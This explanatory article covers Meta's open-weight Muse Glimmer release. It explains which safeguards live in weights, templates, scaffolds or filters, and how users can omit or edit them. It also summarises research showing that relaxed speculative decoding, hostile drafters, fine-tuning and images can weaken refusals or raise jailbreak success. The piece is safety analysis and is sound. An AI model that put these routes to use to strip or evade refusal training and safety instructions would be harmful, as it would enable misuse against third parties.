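# Open-weight AI models with removable parts, and the misuse of modified versions

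## What are the removable parts of an open-weight release, and where do its safeguards sit?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. Most people instead use AI through a website, while the model stays on a company's own computers. That company can monitor what people ask, block some requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't do any of this for copies that run elsewhere.

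An open-weight release often consists of several files. Besides the language model, it may include a component that processes images, a small network that speeds up text generation, and instructions for connecting the model to outside software that runs commands or sends email. Users combine these parts as they like. Some of the developer's safeguards against harmful use are in one of these files, and others are in software that the developer never released.

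Meta's Muse Glimmer is a useful example because Meta ships the model's parts separately. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch on 10 August 2026 and described the models as designed to run on a laptop. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), developers may download Glimmer, modify it and run it on their own hardware. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence.

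### Weights, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens. The software turns each token of the input into a vector, which in Glimmer is a list of 6,656 numbers, and passes the vectors through 52 layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

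The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that this arithmetic uses. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's technical report (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), lists about 29.6 billion of them: about 25.2 billion in the layers, 1.3 billion that turn tokens into vectors, 1.3 billion that turn vectors back into token probabilities, and 1.8 billion in the component for images. A model's tendency to decline certain requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and none of those weights is a written rule.

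Training sets a model's weights. Meta first distilled Glimmer from its larger model, Muse Spark. For most of this stage, training adjusted Glimmer's weights to bring its token probabilities close to Muse Spark's on the same text. Meta then fine-tuned Glimmer, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training.

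Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them again on their own examples. Much of the worry about open weights starts here, because the fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch post from the website where Meta published the files, lists one data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory as the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning. Retraining all the weights takes eight such cards. A person can rent either setup by the hour.

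Meta calls Glimmer open source, but Greyling points out in *Meta Muse Glimmer* that the training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can modify the released model but cannot repeat its training with one part changed, for example to see how it would have turned out without safety training.

### The files in Muse Glimmer

Meta spreads the release over four repositories on Hugging Face. One holds the weights at full precision, one holds compressed files for home computers, one holds versions prepared for a particular runtime on personal devices, and one holds the helper network. The compressed files show the separation most plainly. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the page that accompanies them, gives these sizes:

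| File | Size | What it does | Works alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.8 GB | Takes in text and produces text | Yes |
| Language model, higher-quality build | 19.7 GB | The same; an alternative to the smaller build | Yes |
| Vision encoder | 1.4 GB | Turns images into vectors for the language model | No |
| Drafter | 1.6 GB | Proposes tokens to save time | No |

The language model can run without the vision encoder or the drafter, which Meta describes as additive. A user starts the system with a command that names the language-model file, and can add one option to load the vision encoder and another to load the drafter. Removing either part means leaving its option out of the command or never downloading its file.

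People have ordinary reasons for removing parts, such as saving memory. The language model needs about 17 GB with a working context, about 19 GB with vision, and about 20 GB with both vision and the drafter. Memory is tighter with larger builds. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a setup guide for a widely used program that serves models, covers a 25.42 GB build on a 32 GB graphics card, where adding the drafter makes the program run out of memory at startup. A copy of Glimmer with a part missing is therefore ordinary and is not evidence of its owner's intentions.

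The **vision encoder**, which Meta calls the perception encoder, is a network that turns an image into vectors that the language model can process like words. It cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The software then merges neighbouring squares in groups of four and converts the result to the 6,656-number format that the language model uses for text. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 squares and ends up as 256 "visual tokens". The language model then answers the question about the picture or declines to. Meta kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout Glimmer's training, so anything Glimmer learned about refusing is stored in other parts of the model.

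The **drafter** is a small network that speeds up generation by proposing several tokens at once, which the main model then accepts or corrects. It does not contain a second, less guarded chatbot. Meta's drafter takes as input the main model's internal vectors at five of the 52 layers and uses the main model's tables for converting between tokens and vectors, so vLLM calls it "useless on its own". Hugging Face's demonstration page, *Muse Glimmer 30B · private inference*, lets visitors choose between the main model and the drafter, but the drafter option runs the main model because the drafter has no way to generate text by itself.

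How separable a part looks depends largely on packaging. In the full-precision release, the vision encoder and the language model share a 59.58 GB package, and only the drafter has its own repository, of 5.11 GB. Someone who loads that package and never sends it a picture is effectively running a text model, although the encoder's weights are still in memory. The networks are the same in both releases. Meta divided them into files differently because the programs that load them expect different file layouts, and that choice alone probably doesn't change the risk of misuse much.

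Compression also modifies a model, though mildly. The 16.8 GB file stores most weights in roughly 4 bits each, where the original uses 16. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% for the smaller build and 0.2% for the larger. Other organisations have published their own compressed copies, in which nearly every weight differs slightly from the one Meta trained.

### The parts that are not in the box

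Two further parts matter for safety, and neither is among Glimmer's files.

A **scaffold** is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Glimmer begins each message with a label naming the recipient, which can be the model itself (for private reasoning), a named tool, or the user. When the label names a tool, the scaffold takes the text that follows, runs the command, and feeds the result back to the model. The model by itself only produces text, so a command to delete a file has no effect unless a scaffold runs it.

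Meta built Glimmer to work with scaffolds that others make, and names two, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which both run on the user's own machine. Meta's sample instructions for OpenClaw, printed in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, include tools for reading and writing files, executing commands, controlling a web browser, sending messages and scheduling jobs. The weights alone reveal little of this power. The same 16.8 GB file can be used for chat in one configuration (a particular combination of parts, settings and scaffold) and to operate somebody's computer in another.

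A **filter** is a separate classifier, often a small model, that screens what goes into a model or what comes out of it. A company that runs a chatbot can place one before the model to catch dangerous requests and another after it to catch dangerous answers. Neither filter changes the model's weights. Meta recommends that people who deploy Glimmer add guardrails suited to their use. It also mentions a lightweight safety mechanism that acts while the model runs, but its list of released artifacts contains no filter.

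### Where the safeguards sit

How long a safeguard lasts with a user who doesn't want it depends largely on where it sits. The user can remove a filter stored in its own file by deleting that file. Behavior trained into the language model lasts as long as the user keeps that model and doesn't change its weights. The table sorts common safeguards by location and shows where Glimmer's stated safeguards fit.

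| Location | How the safeguard works | How a user removes it | In Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer keeps hazardous material out of what the model learns from | Not by omission, since there is nothing to leave out; the user has to edit the weights by teaching the missing material | Meta describes filtering for quality, duplicates and overlap with benchmarks, and names no filter for hazardous topics |
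| Refusal training and similar habits in the weights | The model declines, or behaves more carefully | By editing the weights | Safety fine-tuning, safety reinforcement learning, and data-handling principles |
| Chat template and system prompt | Text around the user's message sets the format and gives standing instructions | By omission, or by rewriting the text | A template inside the model file; a safety paragraph in the sample OpenClaw prompt |
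| Filters | A classifier blocks requests or answers | By omission | None among the released files |
| Scaffold permissions | The scaffold limits commands, files and network access, or asks first | By omission, usually through a setting | Left to OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or whatever else the user picks |
| A host's monitoring | The company running the model logs use and can cut it off | Not at all while the user stays with that host; by omission once the user runs a private copy | Only for people who use a hosted copy |

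All three safeguards that Meta names as training measures are in the second row. The safety fine-tuning used curated examples of refusing harmful requests, giving measured answers to borderline ones, and handling tools and permissions properly. The reinforcement learning worked on the model's own attempts, penalising policy violations and rewarding helpful answers to legitimate requests. The rewards matter because a model that learns only from penalties tends to refuse too much.

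The data-handling principles are the most instructive of the three because Meta moved them from one row of the table to another. Meta wanted Glimmer to share only what a task calls for when it writes to other people on its user's behalf. It first gave Muse Spark detailed written instructions to do this and recorded how it behaved. It discarded the recordings in which Muse Spark shared too much, shared too little or failed at the task. It then deleted the instructions from the remaining recordings and trained Glimmer on them, so Glimmer learned to act as though the instructions were there. Meta says this adds a layer of defence beyond what system prompts alone can achieve. That is sound when the concern is a user leaving out the system prompt, which is easy to do, because removing the trained habit requires changing the weights.

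Of the safeguards that Meta trained into Glimmer's weights, it is mainly the refusals of harmful requests that hinder a malicious owner, because they protect other people from the user. The data-handling principles mostly protect the user, and the people in the user's address book, from an assistant that reveals too much. Much of the agent training also protects the user, by teaching Glimmer to resist prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page or e-mail in the hope that the model will obey them. Someone who wants to misuse Glimmer has little reason to remove that defence and some reason to keep it, since a hijacked assistant is no use to a criminal either.

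Safeguards in the chat template and system prompt are the easiest to remove. A chat template is a short program that arranges the conversation into the format the model saw in training, and Meta embeds a 9,992-character template in each compressed file. The sample OpenClaw prompt includes a paragraph stating that the model has no goals of its own and instructing it not to seek power, copy itself or bypass safeguards. Because this paragraph is only text in a file, a user can leave it out without any skill or any change to the weights.

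A limit that looks firm may sit only in the template. Meta tells users that Glimmer's reasoning cannot be switched off, because the template opens the reasoning channel every time. Yet Unsloth, a company that republishes the model, advertises toggles for thinking in its own software on its page *Muse-Glimmer-30B*. The page does not explain how the toggles work. The most likely explanation is that the limit was never in the weights, and that a different template, or different software around it, removes it. Switching off reasoning is not dangerous in itself, but a safety instruction in the template would have been no harder to get around.

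Scaffold permissions depend on who sets them. OpenClawBot's *Exec Approvals* describes a system in which a command runs on the host machine only if the policy and a list of allowed commands permit it and the owner, if they have chosen to be asked, approves it. But according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default on the host machine is to run commands without asking, so an owner who wants this safeguard has to switch it on. Like the defence against prompt injection, it mainly protects the owner, because a person who wants the computer to do harm will approve the command.

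Some safeguards depend on both the weights and the scaffold. In Meta's training examples for OpenClaw, outside text, such as a web page, is wrapped in a security notice and in markers that label it as untrusted. Training taught Glimmer to treat text inside such markers with suspicion. That habit is in the weights, but the scaffold inserts the markers. If a user picks a scaffold that does not insert them, nothing triggers the habit, and a developer would have to measure how much of the protection remains. It would be wrong to consider such a safeguard permanent just because part of it is trained in.

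Monitoring by a host is the only safeguard listed here that a user cannot remove from within, but it is also the easiest to avoid. Hugging Face rents out managed copies of Glimmer and points customers to documentation on logs and monitoring. DeepInfra's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* offers the same model behind a login and charges by the token. Both companies can know who their customers are, but they have no control over someone who downloads the 16.8 GB file and runs it at home, where the only logs are those the owner chooses to keep.

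### Leaving out, replacing, editing and adding

Discussions of modified models often run together four acts that differ in skill, cost and effect.

*Leaving a part out* means running the system without a component such as the vision encoder, drafter, filter or system prompt. This requires no training or special hardware and usually saves memory. It can remove only the safeguards contained in the omitted part. Neither of Glimmer's two optional files contains a safeguard that Meta describes, so if a user omits both, the model keeps all of its refusal training.

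Users can also *replace* one part with another. z-lab's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-DFlash2*, a third-party drafter, replaces Meta's official one and runs faster. Users who move from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent are replacing the scaffold. A drafter has to fit the main model its makers trained it for, whereas almost any scaffold works with almost any model that writes tool calls in a format the scaffold can parse.

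*Editing a part* means changing its contents. For the language model, this usually means fine-tuning or some other calculation that alters the weights directly. The result is a derivative, the general term for a model or system made by changing, compressing, recombining or further training a released one. It is a refusal-removed derivative if the change was meant to stop the model from declining harmful requests and did so. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by editing.

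*Adding a part* means attaching something the release did not include. It can make a system more capable, as when a user gives a chat model a scaffold with browser access. It can also make a system safer. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a tool that puts OpenClaw inside a sandbox, restricts its network access and file writing, and routes every request to the model through a controlled gateway. Because Glimmer is open, one person can run it without a filter, and a school or hospital can attach a stricter filter than Meta would have shipped.

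The boundaries between these acts are not always clear. z-lab made its drafter by fine-tuning Meta's own, so it edited the part before replacing it. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. It belongs with editing because it changes how the language model behaves, even though users can keep the extra weights in a separate file, which makes them look like an addition.

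The most important overlap between editing weights and replacing parts is that an edited language model can be shared as a replacement file. Editing takes some skill and a good graphics card, but only one person has to do it. Once that person uploads the edited model, everyone else can download it and swap it for the original. Anyone comparing the difficulty of removing parts with that of editing weights therefore has to specify whether they mean the difficulty for the person who makes the edit or for those who download it.

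### The question about separability

Open weights carry a risk of misuse whether they come in one file or in five. If Meta had published Glimmer as a single block, with the vision encoder and the drafter fused into the language model and no support for outside scaffolds, people could still have downloaded it, fine-tuned the refusals away, written their own agent software and shared the result. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other available tools. Releasing Glimmer in parts adds marginal risk if it lets people do harm that an equally capable open model in one piece would not allow, or lets them do it more cheaply, or lets more people do it. Comparing Glimmer with a chatbot behind a company's website would instead measure the effect of open weights, which is probably much larger.

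Removable parts add risk of their own only if at least one of three things is true. A part that users can omit might hold a safeguard that the rest of the system lacks. A new combination of parts might behave worse than the one the developer tested, for instance because the model refuses typed requests but complies when the same requests appear in a picture. Or the division into parts might make editing easier by isolating the piece that an attacker wants to change. If none of these is true of a given part, the option to remove it is just a convenience for people with limited computer memory, and the risk lies in the language model's weights, which nobody can leave out.

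## Does removing or replacing the drafter change what the model says?

Removing Glimmer's drafter makes the model slower but does not change how likely it is to give any particular answer. Replacing the drafter does not change these probabilities either, even if someone has trained the new one to comply with every harmful request. The rule the software uses to check the drafter's proposals keeps the probabilities the same for any drafter, but a looser rule or a bug in the software can change them.

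### How the software checks a draft

A language model normally needs one full pass through its layers for every token. Much of the time goes on moving the weights from memory to the processor, so checking several tokens in one pass often takes little longer than producing one. Speculative decoding exploits this. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the method at Google, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, arrived at it independently at DeepMind. One round has five steps:

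1. The drafter proposes k tokens. At each position it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability q and draws its proposal accordingly.
2. The main model processes all the proposals in a single pass, which yields its own probability p for every token at each position.
3. The software goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q). If the main model rates a token at least as likely as the drafter does, the software always accepts it. If the main model rates it half as likely, the software accepts it half the time.
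4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from max(0, p − q), scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1. This favours the tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely.
5. If the software accepts all k proposals, it draws one more token from the main model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

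### Why the drafter has no influence on the answer

Take any token x. It can enter the text in two ways. In one, the drafter proposes it and the software accepts it, which happens with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall acceptance rate, a. In the other, the software rejects the proposal, which happens with probability 1 − a, and then draws x as the replacement. The values of max(0, p − q) add up to exactly 1 − a, so scaling them means dividing by 1 − a, and the two factors cancel. The probability of x entering this way is therefore

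max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

The two add up to p(x), which does not depend on q. The same argument applies at each later position, given the text so far, so every complete reply is as likely as it would be if the main model had written it alone.

Suppose the main model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and each choice is a single token. Someone attaches an adversarial drafter that proposes "comply" 80% of the time.

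| | Refuse | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (p) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hostile drafter (q) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting such a proposal | 1 | 0.125 | |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The software accepts only 30% of the proposals, and the output is still 0.9 and 0.1.

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) built a drafter of this kind by training a small Llama model to prefer the answers that human raters had rejected. When the small model ran alone, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93% to 2%. Kadadekar then used it as the drafter for an unmodified Llama model three times its size. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary drafter.

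That test covered only small models and one serving program, and it used temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token. Meta recommends running Glimmer at temperature 1, where the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The proof covers that case too, and there is some evidence that working software behaves as the proof predicts. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated with a drafter at temperature 1 with a similar number generated without one, and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared.

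The guarantee concerns probabilities, so the wording of a particular reply can still differ. At temperature 1, it would differ between two runs anyway. At temperature zero, it can differ because of rounding, since a computer that checks several tokens at once adds numbers in a different order from one that produces them one at a time. In Kadadekar's main test, about 9% of outputs differed from what the main model wrote alone, but only ten of 2,859 received a different safety score, and refusal rates on the harmful requests stayed the same. *SpecPilot* (2026) explains that such changes are usually harmless because rounding can change a token only where two candidates are nearly tied. In its tests, the probabilities of the two competing tokens were within about 26% of each other where the texts first diverged.

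### What a bad drafter costs

A hostile or badly matched drafter slows the system. Each pass of the main model always yields one token, plus a second if the software accepts the drafter's first proposal, a third if it also accepts the second, and so on. If the drafter proposes k tokens and every acceptance has the same probability a, the average number of tokens per pass is 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, which equals (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a).

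Glimmer's drafter works in blocks of 16 tokens. Hugging Face explains that one of these is an anchor, a token that is already settled, so k is really 15. With an acceptance rate of 0.8, the formula gives about 4.9 tokens per pass. With the hostile drafter's 0.3 it gives about 1.4. (Setting k to 16 gives the same figures to one decimal place.)

Rejected proposals also waste computation. The main model processes 16 positions in every pass, or about 3.3 positions per finished token at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and about 11 at 0.3. A graphics card with spare computing power can do this extra work without slowing down, but other hardware may not be able to. *Lossless but Not Free* found that several setups on Apple computers ran slower with a drafter than without one.

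This is why developers keep trying to build better drafters. Glimmer's is based on DFlash (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026), which proposes a whole block of tokens in a single pass, whereas older drafters proposed one token at a time. DFlash does this well because it reads the main model's internal vectors, which contain information about several tokens ahead. When Chen, Liang and Liu trained a version without access to those vectors, the speedup was typically two to three times. With them, it reached about six times on an 8-billion-parameter model.

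A drafter that fills in every position at once may combine words from different possible replies. If a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", for example, it may propose "of problem". In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a small component that adjusts each proposal to the token before it, and another that estimates which proposals the main model will accept, so that the main model need not check the rest. In the Chinese company DeepSeek's service, DSpark made one model's replies 60–85% faster for each user than its previous drafter had, at the same total load.

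Developers can add such drafters without changing the main model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes freezing the main model during the drafter's initial training, and later training both together while blocking the drafter's training signal from the main model's weights. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, released DSpark drafters for three models in its existing LFM2.5 family. Like Glimmer's drafter, the one in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark-GGUF* is a separate file that works only with its main model.

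### Faster generation and high-volume misuse

Meta measured Glimmer's compressed 16.8 GB build with and without its drafter, in tokens per second:

| Hardware | Without drafter | With drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 74.9 | 233.4 |
| Apple M4 Max laptop | 23.7 | 37.8 |
| Apple M5 Max laptop | 26.6 | 50.2 |

These figures are probably near the upper end of what users will see. Meta ran one request at a time at temperature 0, and drafters tend to do worse when the main model picks tokens at random. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' translation tests, the speedup fell from 3.4 times at temperature 0 to 2.6 times at temperature 1. The type of text matters too. Hugging Face found Glimmer's drafter particularly well suited to structured output such as code, and Cheng and colleagues measured more tokens per pass on mathematics (5.57) and code (5.12) than on chat (3.49).

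Speed could matter for misuse that depends on volume, such as spam, fraud messages or fake reviews. By Meta's figures, one RTX 5090 running all day would produce about 20 million tokens with the drafter and 6.5 million without it. If a fraudulent e-mail takes 400 tokens, that is roughly 50,000 e-mails a day instead of 16,000. The real numbers would be lower, because Glimmer also generates reasoning tokens before it answers. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes in its ethics statement that faster generation could lower the cost of harmful uses.

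The extra risk from including a drafter is probably small. A spammer would run many requests at once, which is when drafters help least, because checking doubtful proposals takes up capacity that other requests could use. A spammer could also triple the output by adding two more graphics cards. A drafter speeds up refusals as much as compliance, so it helps only people whose requests the main model already answers, including those who attach it to a refusal-removed derivative. Leaving the drafter out makes misuse slower.

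### When the software relaxes the check

Some software trades exactness for speed. Leviathan and colleagues describe a simple version that multiplies q by a number l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p. The smaller l is, the more proposals the software accepts. In their translation test, lowering l from 1 to 0.1 raised the speedup from 2.5 to 5 times. The method still guarantees that no token becomes more than 1/l times as likely as the main model would make it.

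That guarantee can do very little to protect refusals. In the example above, setting l to 0.5 makes the software accept a quarter of the "comply" proposals instead of an eighth, which raises the chance of complying from 10% to 20%. Setting l to 0.1 makes it accept every proposal, so the system complies 80% of the time, the same as the hostile drafter alone.

Ordinary drafters cause a milder form of the same problem, since small models tend to be easier to trick. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six relaxed rules on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. The main model, Qwen3-8B, resisted 89.5% of them on its own, and its small drafter resisted 19.5%. Averaged over the six rules and a range of settings, the pair kept 78% of the main model's advantage over the drafter, which means it resisted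 about 74% of the jailbreaks. The attacks' success rate therefore rose from roughly one in ten to one in four. On school mathematics problems the pair kept 93% of the advantage, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would have noticed little change.

The damage comes mostly from the first few tokens. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as an answer, so one wrongly accepted token can determine whether the model refuses. A mathematics solution depends more evenly on all its steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed applying the exact rule to the opening tokens and the relaxed rule afterwards. Checking one token strictly recovered most of the lost resistance in the Qwen pair, while the Llama pair needed about four. Neither change slowed generation much.

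Even the exact rule, which in theory keeps 100% of the main model's advantage, scored between 91% and 102% on the two security tests, so small differences mean little. The claim that safety suffers more than usefulness also looks weaker for larger models. With Qwen3-32B, which is close to Glimmer in size, the relaxed rules kept 73% of the advantage on jailbreaks but only 65% on a coding test. Safety still fell, but code quality fell too, so a developer would have had a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

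Kadadekar also tried a relaxed setting and found no loss of safety, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The results probably differ because Kadadekar's setting behaves almost like the exact rule at temperature zero, whereas the rules Zhang and colleagues tested can still accept tokens that are not the main model's first choice. *Judge Decoding* (2025) goes further by replacing the comparison of probabilities with a trained judge of whether a proposal is good enough. The paper lists as a limitation that the judge could pass unsafe tokens the main model would never produce. It reports no such cases but did not investigate the question thoroughly.

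Relaxed rules are mainly a risk for people who run a model for others and want it to keep refusing harmful requests. A host that turns on a relaxed rule to save money may weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Someone who runs Glimmer at home and wants harmful answers gains little from a relaxed rule, because controlling the software already gives them simpler ways to influence how a reply begins.

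### Faulty implementations

The proof also assumes that the software works correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) lists places where it can go wrong, including storing both models' intermediate results, checking several drafted tokens in one pass, and handling the end of a reply. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found corrupted output in published programs that process requests in batches. Some lost track of each token's position in the text, and others let their stored results get out of sync. A common automatic measure of text quality did not reveal the errors. After repairs, 90.8–97.3% of outputs matched exactly.

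A subtler mistake is to let a proposal's content affect whether the software checks it. Suppose that both models give "yes" and "no" equal odds, and that the software checks only "yes" proposals. If the drafter proposes "no", the software drops the proposal and the main model draws again. Half the time, the drafter proposes "yes" and the software accepts it. The other half of the time, the main model draws again and produces "yes" in half of those cases. The output is therefore "yes" 75% of the time, although both models give it a probability of 50%. To avoid this bias, Cheng and colleagues designed DSpark's scheduler to look at each token only after deciding whether to check it.

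Bugs like these are hard to test for. *SpecPilot* points out that rounding makes correct software fail a test that requires identical text, and that faulty software can still pass an accuracy test. Nothing in these studies suggests that such bugs make harmful answers in particular more likely. A user who suspects a bug can switch off the drafter.

*Mistletoe* (2026) shows that attackers can also eliminate the speed gain by making the main model reject most of a drafter's proposals, while leaving the answers largely unchanged. This is a nuisance for a company that pays for the computing time, but it does not produce harmful content.

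### Companion models that do steer the output

Some systems use a second model to change the main model's output, often to make it safer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small model, trained to be safe, to steer a larger one during generation. It also describes an earlier method, SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes a safer copy of the main model and chooses each token from those that both the original and the copy rank highly.

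Because such a companion's probabilities affect the output, it is not a drafter in the sense used here, even when it is small, sits in its own file and proposes tokens. Suppose a main model refuses a harmful request 40% of the time and a safety companion refuses it 95% of the time. If the software averages the two, the system refuses 67.5% of the time. If it uses the companion as a drafter under the exact rule, the system still refuses 40% of the time. Removing the companion therefore lowers the refusal rate to 40% in the first arrangement but only slows the system in the second.

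Steering can provide substantial protection. *SafeSpec* (2026) builds a safety step into speculative decoding. With Qwen3-32B as the main model and a 4-billion-parameter drafter, jailbreaks succeeded 5% of the time on average, and the system wrongly refused 11% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 20% for SafeDecoding. A cruder version of SafeSpec that refused whenever it detected danger cut the jailbreak success rate to 1%, but wrongly refused 67% of the harmless questions.

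An owner can remove any of these protections by running the main model alone, just as they could delete a filter. They could also use steering to make the system refuse less often, by mixing in the scores of a companion that rarely refuses, without changing the main model's weights. Meta ships no steering companion with Glimmer, and its documentation describes the drafter as giving the "same outputs".

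## What changes when vision is removed, swapped or added?

Removing Glimmer's vision encoder removes its ability to use pictures but leaves its refusals of typed requests in place. Adding vision to a text-only model can do more damage, because users can then make requests through pictures, which text-based refusal training covers unevenly. The training that teaches the model to use pictures can also weaken its refusals of typed requests.

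### How a picture enters the language model

Glimmer's encoder has about 1.8 billion parameters. It receives each 14-by-14-pixel square of a picture as 588 numbers (a red, green and blue value for every pixel). As Hugging Face explains, one matrix multiplication turns each square into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the square's position. Fifty layers then adjust each vector in light of the others, so that the vector for a patch of brown can come to indicate fur on a dog. Each vector has 1,536 numbers, so merging four neighbouring vectors gives one with 6,144. A small final component, the projector, converts the merged vector to the language model's format.

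The resulting visual tokens are inserted among the vectors of the typed words. Meta's model card, which Unsloth reposted, lists a limit of 4,096 visual tokens per image. That is enough for a 1,792 by 1,792 pixel image and takes up about 3% of Glimmer's 131,072-token context.

A visual token doesn't have to match any word in the vocabulary, so a filter that processes only typed text cannot screen it. The vectors that the encoder and projector produce also go straight into the language model, without the check it applies to a drafter's proposals.

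### What remains without the encoder

Without its vision encoder, Glimmer is a text model with about 27.8 billion parameters. It can no longer read charts or scanned documents, help someone identify a person or a house from a photograph, or operate a computer by looking at the screen. With vision, it scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, and 75.4% on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot. It can still do much of its agent work without vision, because a scaffold can let it run commands, edit files and read web pages as text.

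Removing vision eliminates some protective uses. A forum can't use the text-only model to flag violent pictures, and an assistant can't detect a passport in a photo its user is about to post. But removing vision also closes one route for prompt injection, because the model never receives pictures that could contain hidden instructions.

The owner can reverse all of this by reloading the 1.4 GB file. They can also have another program describe a picture and paste the description into the prompt.

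*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Glimmer refused requests with and without an image. Glimmer was given 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky, first as text alone and then with an image that had no content. The encoder contributes nothing when there is no image, so the text-only results also show how Glimmer behaves with the encoder removed. It refused 90.1% of the harmful requests as text and 92.5% with the image, compared with 63.5% and 67.0% of the harmless ones. Glimmer was slightly more willing to answer without an image, but this may have little to do with vision, because a long passage of irrelevant text made it at least as strict as the image did.

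### Do refusals learned from text hold for pictures?

Other models react more strongly to an image. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. A single refusal rate cannot show whether a model has become better at recognising harm or just more reluctant to answer anything, so they calculated two numbers. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

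separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A lower threshold means the model refuses more. Glimmer's threshold was −0.81 with text alone and −0.94 with the image. With text alone, its separation was 0.94, the lowest of all 22 settings, meaning it was the worst at telling these particular harmful and harmless requests apart.

The image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making models stricter in ten and looser in seven. One small model went from refusing 40% of the harmless requests to 74%. An older research model went from refusing 62% of the harmful requests to 29%.

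An image with no content seems to take effect at the last step, where the model decides whether to refuse or answer. These models read from left to right, so an image placed after the request cannot change how they process the request's words, yet it still shifted the threshold for refusing. One model refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without the image and 82 with it. When the researchers stopped later positions from using the visual tokens, the model refused 55.

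What a picture shows can matter too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, took 472 harmful intentions and combined three kinds of typed request with eight image conditions, which gave about 11,300 samples for each of ten models. Averaged over the ten models, the main results were:

| Typed request | Picture | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
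|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 93% | 79–100% |
| Harmful | Shows something harmful | 91% | 68–100% |
| Neutral: list the steps of the activity shown | Contains harmful writing | 88% | 62–100% |
| Neutral: list the steps of the activity shown | Shows something harmful | 65% | 10–93% |
| Harmless and unrelated | Shows something harmful | 18% | 4–42% |

Refusals transfer fairly well when the picture contains writing, because the models process the words much like typed text. They transfer less well when the harm is visible only in a scene. Some of that gap may come from photographs that leave the activity unclear, so an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected a danger and failed to refuse. The low refusal rate for unrelated questions is mostly desirable, since the picture beside a harmless question is little reason to refuse it.

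Li and colleagues then searched inside the language models for individual neurons that cause refusals. Using typed requests, they found between 48 and 130 per model. Disabling these lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral request by 20 points. When they searched using pictures instead, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. A model's refusals of pictures therefore seem to rely largely on what its language model learned from text. The researchers did not look inside the encoders or projectors.

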